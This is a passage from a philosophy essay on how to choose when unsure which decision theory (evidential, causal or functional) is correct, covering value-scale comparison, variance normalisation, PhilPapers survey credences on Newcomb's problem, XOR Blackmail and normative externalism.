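On the second account, we have to construct the values from the agent's preferences, because nothing outside supplies them. Decision theorists do this with representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value, for some probability function and some value function. In 1999, Joyce proved a very general theorem of this kind that covers both EDT and CDT. He starts from preferences and comparative beliefs that are conditional on suppositions. For example, an agent might prefer a walk, supposing it is sunny, to reading indoors, supposing it rains. She might also think rain is more likely, supposing it is cloudy, than a breeze is, supposing it is sunny. If her attitudes meet Joyce's general conditions, they determine a unique probability function, and a value function that is unique except for the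 choice of zero point and unit. Further conditions make the suppositions behave either evidentially or causally, which gives EDT and CDT as special cases.

But no agent can meet both sets of further conditions. If her preferences fit EDT, they don't fit CDT, so it seems only one of the two value functions can be built from the preferences she has.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using a single supposition on which the theories cannot disagree, a tautology such as "either it will rain or it won't". Supposing a tautology gives the agent no news and changes nothing in the world, so evidential and causal supposition are equivalent. Preferences under this one supposition are enough to construct a value function that both theories can use. They note one exception, where the agent is certain that something won't happen but thinks it might if she acted differently. They also report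 that Joyce himself accepts the account of value in Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, and treats causal expected value as the same quantity evaluated under the supposition that the agent performs the act.

Because the theorem does not fix the unit, it shows only that the two theories share a family of value functions. An objector can still ask why both should use the same member of that family. The best answer is that the preferences belong to one agent, who has one set of values. The same idea supports the first defence.

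### The objection from total and average utilitarianism

MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists should usually act on EDT, because the existence of other agents whose choices are correlated with theirs raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. A critic may suspect that the common scale favors EDT unfairly.

Calibrating EDT and CDT where there are no correlations might look partisan, and a similar worry arises for total and average utilitarianism. Suppose we calibrate those two views so that they have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant. Giving everyone in a world of n people one more unit of wellbeing is then n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view. With eight billion people, the total view would settle almost every dispute, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be correct. *Moral Uncertainty* adds that if we calibrated them at a world of 10^100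 people instead, the average view would settle almost every real dispute. Some philosophers reject the one-person scale for this reason.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the analogy fails. They claim that on the one-person scale, the stakes are never higher for the average view than for the total view. They then use a case called Evil Twin to show that with a shared value function, the stakes can be higher for CDT than for EDT.

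An agent will give her winnings to an effective charity. The clear box holds $10,000. The opaque box holds $20,000 if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Her evil twin, whose choice is perfectly correlated with hers, faces the same problem with every sum halved. He will give his winnings to an anti-charity, and each dollar he gives cancels the good done by one of hers.

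Without the twin, the evidential calculation is:

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800

EEV(both boxes) = $10,000 + 0.01 × $20,000 = $10,200

so EDT favours one box by $9,600. With the twin, each option is also evidence of a donation to the anti-charity, half as large as the agent's own:

| | Her expected donation | His expected donation | Net evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $19,800 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
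| Both boxes | $10,200 | $5,100 | $5,100 |

With the twin, EDT favours taking one box by only $4,800. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still better by $10,000, because the agent can affect neither the twin's choice nor the contents of the opaque box. Under the credence-weighted rule, she should therefore take one box if her credence in EDT is above about 68%, compared with about 51% without the twin.

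The example shows that correlation with another agent can work against EDT. But CDT would be ahead even without the twin, since $9,600 is already less than $10,000. Almost Equal Amounts would have illustrated the point about higher stakes more clearly, because there CDT has $980,000 at stake and EDT has nothing.

The claim about average utilitarianism is also too strong. It is true only when the options involve the same number of people. Suppose the choice is between a world with one person whose wellbeing is 10 and a world with two people at 5.5 each. The total view favours the second world by 1, and the average view favours the first by 4.5. So both scales allow exceptions, and the mere possibility of exceptions can't make one of them fair. How often the exceptions arise may matter more, and for EDT this depends partly on whether opposed twins are common in the universe.

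MacAskill and colleagues can give a better reply by citing their reason for adopting the scale. The choice of a one-person world for comparing total and average utilitarianism was arbitrary, and another choice would have reversed the result. The shared value function can be justified without any such choice, because the agent has only one set of values for either theory to use. If the stakes are then higher for EDT in most of her choices, that doesn't show that the scale is biased towards EDT, just as buying fire insurance doesn't show that a homeowner is biased towards believing his house will burn down.

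### Variance normalisation

Some philosophers think fairness between theories should set the scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every moral theory, and the worst as equally bad. *Moral Uncertainty* shows how equalizing scales can go wrong with the example of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving ten billion lives down to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Her other 1% goes to an absolutist theory that divides almost all acts into permissible and terrible. If each theory's scale has the same length over everything she could ever choose, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. It then follows that Sophie shouldn't lie even if her credence in absolutism is one in a hundred million.

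Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which gives every theory's values the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Normalising a theory means subtracting the mean from each value and dividing the result by the standard deviation. A theory that puts nearly everything at one end of its scale or the other has a large variance for the length of that scale, so equalising the variances shrinks it. Sophie's absolutism therefore loses most of its excess influence.

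The aim is to give every theory "equal say" for a given credence. A theory that ranks all options equally has no say, because it never affects the choice. We can therefore measure a theory's say by its distance from complete indifference. If we treat its values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space, the distance to the nearest point of complete indifference is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider a second definition, based on how much a small increase in credence in a theory would improve the resulting choices by that theory's own standard. Variance normalisation gives theories equal say on both definitions under the assumptions they consider most natural. Other methods do so on one definition or the other under different assumptions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. In the online post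 *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on the project writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Applied to the two options of Newcomb's problem alone, the method gives a strange result. The evidential values are $990,000 and $11,000. Their mean is $500,500, and each lies $489,500 from it, so the standard deviation is $489,500 and the normalised values are +1 for one box and −1 for both. The causal values lie $500 on either side of their mean, so they become −1 for one box and +1 for both. With credence c in EDT:

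W(one box) = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

W(both boxes) = c × (−1) + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − 2c

One-boxing has the higher weighted value only when c is more than 0.5. The choice therefore depends only on which theory has the higher credence, as it does under My Favourite Theory, and the size of the prizes makes no difference. The size of the stakes would make no difference in Clear Gum either, where the stick of gum at stake under CDT would count for as much as the million lives at stake under EDT.

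Defenders of the method don't intend it for one choice at a time. They would equalise the expected variance over all the sets of options that the agent might face, weighting each set by the prior probability of facing it. One of their reasons is that any method of this statistical kind, if applied separately to each choice, can give advice that goes round in a circle. With only two options, normalising turns the decision into a vote in which each theory has as many votes as the agent's credence in it. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank three options as follows:

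- theory 1: A, then B, then C
- theory 2: B, then C, then A
- theory 3: C, then A, then B

She should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, by two votes to one each time.

Normalising choice by choice also removes the information that hedging relies on, because it makes the stakes of every choice equal for every theory that isn't indifferent. Andrew Sepielli raised a similar objection to Lockhart's proposal. The wider method avoids this by requiring only that each theory's values have the same spread over the whole range of possible choices, so a theory can still have a great deal at stake in Clear Gum and very little in Clear Wish.

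How the wider method would treat EDT and CDT depends on what choices the agent expects. If the causal and evidential values are equal in most of them, the two theories have almost the same variance, and normalising gives nearly the same result as using a shared value function. But suppose the agent thinks 99 other people will match every choice she makes, with as much at stake for each of them as for her. Every evidential difference is then 100 times the causal one. The shared value function preserves this factor of 100 and variance normalisation removes it, so the two methods differ in just the situation that worried the critic.

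An agent in that situation should use the shared value function if either argument for it succeeds. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends variance normalisation only for theories that we cannot compare. It makes little sense to worry about being unfair to a theory, as one might be to a person, and when little is at stake according to a theory, the agent should treat its stakes as low.

### Carr's hard problem

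The problems discussed so far are part of what Jennifer Carr calls the "easy" problem of comparison. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, she surveys several solutions to it and finds reason for optimism, though none has become orthodox. Her hard problem concerns theories that rank options without any information about how much better one is than another. These merely ordinal theories have no stakes to put on a common scale, so it is impossible to calculate an expected value with any positive credence in one of them.

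Carr doubts that many such theories are believable. She imagines choosing between giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999 to it, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory could rank these options correctly, but it could not imply that the third is much worse than the second while the second is only slightly worse than the first. She suspects that the plausible theories of this sort do contain some information about how much better one option is than another, but not enough to assign exact numbers. She therefore represents such a theory by a set of value functions, each of which is one way of making the theory precise.

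To average two imprecise theories, we must decide which precise version of the first to pair with which precise version of the second, and the pairing can change the advice. In Carr's example, an agent gives equal credence to two theories, each with two precise versions. Under one pairing, option A has an expected value of 4.5 and option B has 1 in the first case, while A has 0 and B has 2 in the second. Each option is best in one case, so a permissive rule allows both. Under the other pairing, A's expected value is 2.5 or 2 and B's is 1.5 in both cases, so B is never best and the same rule forbids it. Nothing in morality seems to determine which pairing is right.

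EDT and CDT both assign cardinal values to options, and their shared value function also settles how to pair the values used in one theory's calculation with those used in the other's. Suppose that the opaque box may hold a painting, which the agent can value only at somewhere between one and three million dollars. Whichever figure in that range she uses for EDT, she should also use for CDT, since it would make no sense to value the painting at one million if EDT is correct and three million if CDT is.

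The hard problem can still arise for someone who takes both boxes without accepting CDT's formula. She may accept only the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse than another whatever the boxes contain. This principle forbids one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but by itself it gives no measure of how bad a violation would be.

### Valuing an output instead of an act

MacAskill and colleagues claim that their argument also applies to agents who are unsure between CDT and FDT, because FDT's recommendations sometimes differ from CDT's and are sometimes sensitive to non-causal correlations. Extending the argument this way requires a common scale of value for CDT and FDT as well.

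The first defence of the shared value function also applies to FDT. FDT is a theory about how to choose, so an agent can use her own values with it too. She evaluates the output of her decision procedure instead of an act. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable because he models the agent's procedure, the two outputs have the same values under FDT as the two choices have under EDT. If his reliability instead depends on a bodily trait that accompanies one-boxing, the way a lesion accompanies smoking, the prediction does not depend on the output. FDT then favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does. Similarly, the evil twin lowers the stakes under FDT only if he uses the same procedure as the agent.

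The second defence is less secure. MacAskill and colleagues use Joyce's theorem to derive EDT and CDT, but they don't show that the theorem also covers suppositions about what a procedure outputs. If it does, a tautology should again serve as the common starting point, because supposing a tautology doesn't fix what the procedure outputs.

A further complication arises when FDT evaluates a rule that covers several situations. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of being in situation X and will otherwise be in situation Y. In X she can take $1,000. In Y she receives $10, but only if a perfect predictor foresaw that she would refuse the money in X. Before she knows which situation she is in, the rule "take it" is worth 0.001 × $1,000 = $1, and the rule "refuse it" is worth 0.999 × $10 = $9.99. If FDT evaluates the rules in this way, it favours refusing by $8.99. But once she is in X, CDT favours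 taking the money by $1,000, so with equal credence in the two theories she should take it.

On these figures, the two theories assign different values to even simple choices in X. If no predictor were involved, taking the $1,000 would count as a $1,000 gain under CDT but a $1 gain under FDT, although she should take it under both theories. Following MacAskill's footnote, we could make these gains match by dividing FDT's values by the probability of X. But then the $8.99 becomes $8,990, and the agent should refuse the money. She values every dollar equally on both scales, so the shared value function doesn't determine which to use.

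## Philosophers' survey answers as a source of credences

An agent who uses the credence-weighted rule needs starting credences, which he could base on the opinions of people who have studied the problem. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Both this survey and an earlier version they ran in 2009 asked about Newcomb's problem.

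### The PhilPapers surveys

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the 2020 wording as "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" This omits the prizes and the predictor's reliability. Every participant received this question along with the other main ones. They could accept an answer, lean towards it, choose both answers or give a different reply.

The survey targeted regular faculty in philosophy departments that grant a BA and have at least four members, in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, plus philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer, more than for any other main question. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.2% of the remaining 1,071 favoured one box, 39.0% favoured two and 30.8% gave another answer.

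Specialists in decision theory lean much further towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary on the data, gives figures for them and for the departments most like those in the 2009 survey. The 2009 faculty figures come from *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about that survey.

| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
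|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: all faculty surveyed | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2020: all faculty surveyed | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020: departments comparable to 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| 2020: decision theory specialists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Of the 31 specialists in the 2009 survey, 19 favoured two boxes, or 61%.

In comparable departments, faculty opinion on Newcomb's problem hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. Of those who chose a side, 40% were one-boxers in 2009 and 39% in 2020. One-boxing seems to have gained ten points among all faculty surveyed, but PhilPapers warns against comparing those results directly. The 2009 survey concentrated on leading departments, and its percentages include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem.

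### From a share of answers to a credence

Suppose an agent adopts the specialists' shares as his credences. The 2020 percentages correspond to 35 specialists who favored taking two boxes and 10 who favored taking one. He therefore gives one-boxing a 22% credence of being correct, which is its share among the specialists who took a side.

This step is less natural than it looks, because when many well-informed people judge a question independently, a clear majority justifies much more confidence than its percentage share. Suppose the agent starts out undecided and each of the 45 specialists independently has a 60% chance of being right. Each two-boxer then multiplies the odds for two-boxing by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one-boxer divides them by 1.5. There are 25 more two-boxers than one-boxers, so the odds become 1.5^25, or about 25,000 to 1, and the agent's credence in one-boxing should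 fall to about 0.004%. If each specialist has only a 55% chance of being right, it should fall to about 0.7%.

But specialists do not judge independently. They read the same papers, and many learned the subject from one another. The commentary on the 2020 data suggests that in a small field, a single email thread among colleagues could convert several people to two-boxing. If the 45 answers carry only as much evidence as five independent ones in the same proportions, then at 60% reliability the agent's credence in one-boxing is about 24%. He might therefore end up near the raw share, but only because the dependence between the answers happened to remove most of their weight.

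The assumed 60% is a guess. We can't check a decision theorist's record the way we can check a weather forecaster's against the weather. One reason to trust specialists is that support for two-boxing increases with training. In 2009, 40 undergraduates favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while faculty favoured two boxes by 292 to 198. But philosophers who find causal reasoning attractive may also be more likely to stay in the field or to specialise in decision theory, and the survey can't separate this selection effect from learning.

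The commentator thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong" and ranks fields by how well their members would do in Newcomb's problem. Specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy rank first, since about 7 of 17 took one box and 5 took two. But this ranking assumes that one-boxers are right to judge a choice by how much money the people who make it end up with, so anyone who uses it to choose experts has already sided with the one-boxers.

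Even a perfectly reliable group could only tell the agent which option is correct, but he needs to know which theory is correct. A one-boxer need not accept EDT. In PhilPapers' *My philosophical views*, one member accepts one-boxing on the grounds that, when the predictor has an immaculate record, the choice affects the earlier prediction. If so, CDT itself recommends one box. Wolfgang Spohn has also argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. Other respondents may think CDT is probably correct but choose one box as a hedge. The question doesn't mention any prizes, so we can't tell what stakes they had in mind.

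EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box when the predictor models the agent's reasoning, so the survey answers don't distinguish between them either. The two theories disagree when both boxes are transparent. The agent can then see the million, so taking only that box is no longer evidence of anything he cares about, and EDT recommends taking both. FDT still recommends taking one, because the predictor is more likely to put the million there if the agent's procedure outputs "one box". When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of his one-boxers were evidentialists. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

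The two-boxers are also a mixed group. Some may accept the dominance principle but not CDT's formula, and a few may accept EDT but extend the tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. An undecided answer isn't evidence for a third theory. Among specialists in the comparable departments, 9% said they were agnostic or undecided and 5% accepted a combination of views.

Most specialists in the survey favour taking both boxes, but a substantial minority who are familiar with the same arguments do not, which is a reason not to ignore either side. Turning these results into a credence in EDT or FDT requires several assumptions that go beyond the survey data.

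### XOR Blackmail

An agent can also examine the theories herself, and some cases seem to count so strongly against a theory that the number of its supporters hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called XOR Blackmail against EDT. ("XOR" is logicians' shorthand for "one or the other but not both".)

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this. Should she pay?

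If the predictor is perfect, there are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | no letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | no letter, she loses nothing | letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Once she has the letter, paying means that her house is sound. Her evidential expected value is −$1,000 if she pays and −$1,000,000 if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because the output of her decision procedure affects only the conditions under which she gets letters.

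Suppose 1% of such rumours are true. A homeowner who would pay loses $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, for an average of $10,990. One who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. The evidentialist, who pays, therefore loses an extra $990 per rumour without reducing the number of infested houses, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT in this case.

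Unlike in Clear Wish, doubts about the predictor don't remove the problem. If he is right 99% of the time, a homeowner who has the letter should be 50% confident that she has termites if she refuses to pay, but only about 0.01% confident if she pays. The evidential values become −$500,000 for refusing and about −$1,100 for paying, so EDT still recommends paying.

Some critics argue that a theory is false if it gives a clearly wrong answer in even one case, and conclude that EDT deserves no credence. With zero credence, EDT would have no influence under the credence-weighted rule, however much was at stake.

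The inference requires the homeowner to be certain that paying is irrational. But she believes this because of a strong intuition about an unusual case, and convinced evidentialists deny it, so she should treat the intuition as evidence. Suppose she starts with 30% credence in EDT, and thinks she would be 50 times more likely to have this intuition if EDT were false than if it were true. Her credence then drops to about 0.8%, but the rule would still favor EDT's choice in Newcomb's problem, where the threshold is 0.1%. For her credence to fall below that threshold, she would have to consider the intuition about 420 times more likely if EDT were false.

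Such a test might also rule out every theory. The Psychopath Button already seems to refute CDT. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, finds a prisoner's dilemma between perfect deterministic twins even more convincing than Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to CDT. Each twin is certain to do whatever the other does, yet CDT recommends confessing, which leaves both worse off than staying silent would.

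Bentham's Bulldog uses a case of MacAskill's against functional decision theory (FDT). An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but he can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn him to death if he takes it. A very reliable predictor put the bomb there because she expected him to take the right-hand box, and she would have left it out if she had expected him to take the left-hand one. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because someone whose decision procedure outputs that choice will almost always find no bomb there and save $100. Its defenders say that this saving is the benefit of following FDT. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the agent already knows the bomb is in the box, so he gains nothing from burning.

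If each of these judgements justified zero credence, the agent would have no credence in EDT, CDT or FDT, and the rule could not help him. Excluding cases in which a predictor rewards people for following a particular theory wouldn't solve this problem. The predictors in XOR Blackmail and the bomb case respond only to choices, as Newcomb's does, and the twins' dilemma has no predictor. The agent could reserve his credence for some undiscovered theory that gets every case right, but he would still have to choose before anyone discovered it.

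Abandoning EDT would not settle Newcomb's problem. Someone who abandons it because of XOR Blackmail may move their credence to FDT, which recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer but still recommends taking one box. They would then have to decide whether FDT is defined precisely enough to be given any credence.

### Credence in an unfinished theory

According to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent should choose the act a that maximises

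E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is value, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is his observations. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of his decision procedure given those inputs, and "do" means setting that output to a and working out what else would be different.

The procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so it is hard to say what would be the case if it were different. If the procedure outputs "one box", an agent evaluating taking both must ask what would be the case if the procedure had output "two boxes", which is like asking what would be the case if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the formula rests on shaky foundations and that nobody yet knows how to construct the graph. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, also concedes that a full specification would need a theory of such "logical counterfactuals" and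 of when two algorithms are similar.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026) argues that this gap cannot be filled. The post considers a mathematical system that can prove what any program outputs if the program halts. The system already proves that the procedure outputs "one box", so adding the statement that it outputs "two boxes" produces a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Avoiding this would require a principled way to decide which mathematical facts to keep and which to give up. jessicata thinks that this question is not well posed, that the required counterfactuals do not exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. The claim applies only to the 2017 formula, not to related theories.

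Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar objection about Newcomb's problem itself. The predictor is unlikely to run exactly the agent's algorithm, so FDT must settle whether her algorithm would also have given a different output if his had. If FDT settles this by asking what the agent would expect about her prediction on learning his own output, it relies on statistical correlation again. If she predicts from a gene that makes people more likely to take both boxes, for example, the agent's output is evidence about the gene, so on this approach he should take one box, which is the verdict FDT was supposed to avoid.

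Some people who like FDT would accept the statistical version. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* defends it by arguing that two agents with similar but not identical algorithms would then reliably cooperate, whereas they might not under the causal-style version. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a published decision theorist's reply to Bentham's Bulldog, grants that FDT is under-defined but claims that one can build well-defined variants that do what it was meant to do. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the "do" operator directly.

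These variants can recommend different acts. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 agents who reason identically but have different serial numbers. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone does, everyone who didn't volunteer receives $1,000,000. If FDT evaluates a whole policy, the agents all select the same policy, in which the agent with a designated number volunteers and the other 999 get the money. If FDT evaluates each act given the agent's own number, loops believes that nobody volunteers and nobody gets anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version, but they do not explain in their paper how to break the tie between policies that designate different volunteers.

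If jessicata is right, an agent should give no credence to the 2017 formula, because it isn't definite enough to be correct. But he may still suspect that some precise theory with FDT's main verdicts is correct, even though nobody has written it down. He can estimate how likely such a theory is to exist, and then how likely it is to be correct if it does.

Suppose jessicata's argument persuades him to put the probability that such a theory exists at 5%, and he gives it a 20% chance of being correct if it does. His credence in it is then 1%. Suppose he gives all his remaining credence to CDT. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, with the stakes at $979,000 and $1,000, the comparison is

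0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790 for one box

0.99 × $1,000 = $990 for both boxes

He should take one box. Even if only half of that 1% went to versions on which this predictor counts as running his procedure, one-boxing would still be ahead by $3,900. He can treat versions that give no verdict as indifferent, or leave them out and scale up his other credences in proportion. Both methods rank the options the same way.

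### How precise the credences must be

The different readings of the specialist survey produced very different credences, but most lead to the same choice. In the table, theories that favour taking one box have EDT's stakes, and theories that favour taking both have CDT's.

| Reading of the 2020 answers | Credence in one-boxing | Result under the credence-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all philosophers who took a side | 44% | one box, by about $434,000 |
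| Share of specialists who took a side | 22% | one box, by about $217,000 |
| Independent specialists, each 55% reliable | 0.7% | one box, by about $5,500 |
| Independent specialists, each 60% reliable | 0.004% | both boxes, by about $960 |

Only the last reading changes the choice, and it assumes that specialists' answers are independent, which they obviously are not. So an agent who uses the credence-weighted rule can remain very unsure of his credences in the ordinary Newcomb problem. He needs to be more careful when the stakes are close. In MacAskill's equal-stakes version, the threshold is 50%, so a shift in credence from 45% to 55% reverses the choice.

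Under My Favourite Theory, the exact credences matter only when the leading theories are close. A tiny change can then reverse the choice, whatever the stakes. Consider an agent in Newcomb's problem with a credence of 0.38 in CDT, 0.37 in EDT and 0.25 in FDT. He takes both boxes, although 62% of his credence is in theories that favour taking one. If he moves 0.02 from CDT to EDT, a difference too small for any survey to justify, he takes one box.

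Because FDT is unfinished, it is also harder to count theories, as My Favourite Theory requires. Under that rule, an agent with a credence of 0.40 in FDT, 0.35 in CDT and 0.25 in EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If he then splits FDT into separate act and policy versions, with a credence of 0.20 in each, CDT becomes his favourite and he takes both boxes.

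## The book from the year 10,000 and whether norms for such uncertainty exist

An agent who is unsure of his credences might want to find out which decision theory is correct before he chooses. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that a time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000. According to the blurb, our descendants have discovered the correct decision theory, their arguments convince every reader, and the book applies the theory to the problem the agent faces. Reading it costs $5. He will forget the contents as soon as he has chosen, so the book can't bring him fame or help with later decisions.

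EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. Whichever theory is correct, paying $5 for the book and then making the recommended choice is worse than making that choice without paying. So if an agent ought just to do what the correct theory requires, he should not buy the book. MacAskill and colleagues think that refusing would be reckless, and they conclude that some sense of "ought" depends on the agent's uncertainty about decision theory. In their version the boxes hold doses of a life-saving cure, but the value of the book is easier to calculate with money.

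### What the book is worth

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has 70% credence in CDT and 30% in EDT. Without the book he follows the credence-weighted rule and takes one box. If EDT is correct, the book won't change his choice. If CDT is correct, he will switch to taking both boxes, which is better by $1,000 under CDT. The expected gain is therefore

0.3 × $0 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $700

or $695 after paying for the book. If his credence in EDT were below the threshold of about 0.1%, he would take both boxes without the book, and reading it would help only if EDT were correct. Under the credence-weighted rule, he should pay the $5 unless his credence in CDT is below 0.5% or his credence in EDT is below about 0.0005%.

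My Favourite Theory does not support buying the book, because his favourite theory is CDT, and under CDT it is at best a waste of $5. So anyone who thinks he should buy the book has a reason to reject My Favourite Theory too.

Despite the $700, readers of the book may leave poorer than people who refuse it. Suppose the predictor also foresees the book's effect. If CDT is correct, readers take both boxes and leave with about $11,000 on average, while people who refuse the book and take one box leave with about $990,000. A causal decision theorist can answer this as she answers the usual objection that one-boxers end up richer. But an evidentialist who doesn't know what the book contains will regard buying it as terrible news, because it gives him a 70% chance of taking both boxes and so lowers his evidential expected value from $990,000 to about $304,700.

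The $700 calculation leaves out this bad news because it applies EDT only on the supposition that EDT is correct, in which case the book will recommend taking one box. That seems the right way to apply the rule. Still, someone attracted to one-boxing could reasonably hesitate to read the book, so refusing it is less obviously reckless than it first appears.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar choice that avoids this complication because it has no predictor. The doctor Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she survives with 100. If Susan splits it, both survive with 49. Susan gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and the view that it doesn't count at all. Giving either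 patient the whole vial therefore has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 73.5.

For $5, Susan could receive a letter from her future self explaining the answer she reached after long reflection. If the letter settles the question, Susan can achieve 50 or 100, an average of 75. Buying it therefore seems sensible, although on either moral view she would do better to give the whole vial to the right patient and keep the $5.

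### Normative externalism

Some philosophers would deny that refusing the book is a mistake. Normative externalism is the view that what one ought to do depends on the correct norms and not on one's beliefs about them. Weatherson argues in *Running Risks Morally* (2014) that this is true even of people with misleading evidence about the norms. If CDT is correct, an externalist about decision theory would conclude that the agent should take both boxes and keep his $5, however unsure he is. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson applies the view to belief as well as action.

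Weatherson mainly discusses moral uncertainty. In his example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it contains sweetener, but last week she kept arsenic in a similar one. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible, which is true in the story. Each woman has a safe alternative. Weatherson thinks it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle but permissible for Martha to eat the steak. He admits this isn't intuitive, since both seem to be taking a risk for a small benefit.

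One of Weatherson's arguments concerns how people should feel when they discover a mistake. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, where contaminated food makes the spouse ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's. Both sincerely believe they are doing the right thing. Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse but needn't reproach herself, whereas Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed. Weatherson infers that Hannibal did wrong in a sense that doesn't depend on his moral beliefs. The Hannibal example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who denies that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, lists both Harman and Weatherson as holding that one ought simply to do what the true moral theory requires.

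This argument is less persuasive for decision theory. Suppose CDT is correct, and a convinced evidentialist learns this after taking one box. He may feel foolish about the $1,000 he left behind, but guilt would be strange, even if he was playing for charity. He is more like Hannah than Hannibal, because he valued the right things but was mistaken about how to pursue them.

Another case Weatherson discusses, which Dan Moller devised to show that people should take account of moral risk, is closer to Newcomb's problem. Frank, the dean of a medical school, asks a ten-member ethics committee about two research plans. Plan A would save him some paperwork. All ten members consider plan B permissible, but four consider plan A a moral catastrophe. Weatherson agrees that Frank should normally listen to the four, because they probably know something about the plan's effects. But he thinks their opinion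 should make no difference to Frank if everyone agrees about the effects and the four object only because they are Kantians. In this version, both plans pass every other moral test, but plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the demand to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow.

The agent in Newcomb's problem is in much the same position. He knows the prizes, the predictor's record and both expected values, so he and the specialists disagree only about theory. By Weatherson's reasoning, their survey answers shouldn't affect what he does. But the same reasoning applies to Clear Gum, where a million lives are at stake under EDT and a stick of gum under CDT. It implies that if CDT is correct, someone with 30% credence in EDT does nothing wrong by taking the gum. This is much harder to accept than the verdict about Frank.

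Critics of externalism also complain that nobody can use the advice to follow the correct theory. Weatherson replies that a norm for uncertain people has the same problem, since they may be unsure of that norm too, which threatens a regress. Isaacs and Levinstein give him some indirect support in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, where they argue that people are often unsure of their own credences and so could not reliably follow even the correct decision theory.

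In Isaacs and Levinstein's example, Jane has 50% credence that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 50% and costs her $1 if it is. The bet is worth $0.50 to her by the usual calculation, but she will lose it because her credence is in fact 50%. They propose versions of EDT and CDT that forbid the bet because of Jane's actual credence, even though she isn't sure what it is. If such theories are acceptable, a norm can depend on facts that an agent cannot identify. This answers one objection to externalism, but it doesn't show that the agent should refuse the book.

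### The charge of fetishism

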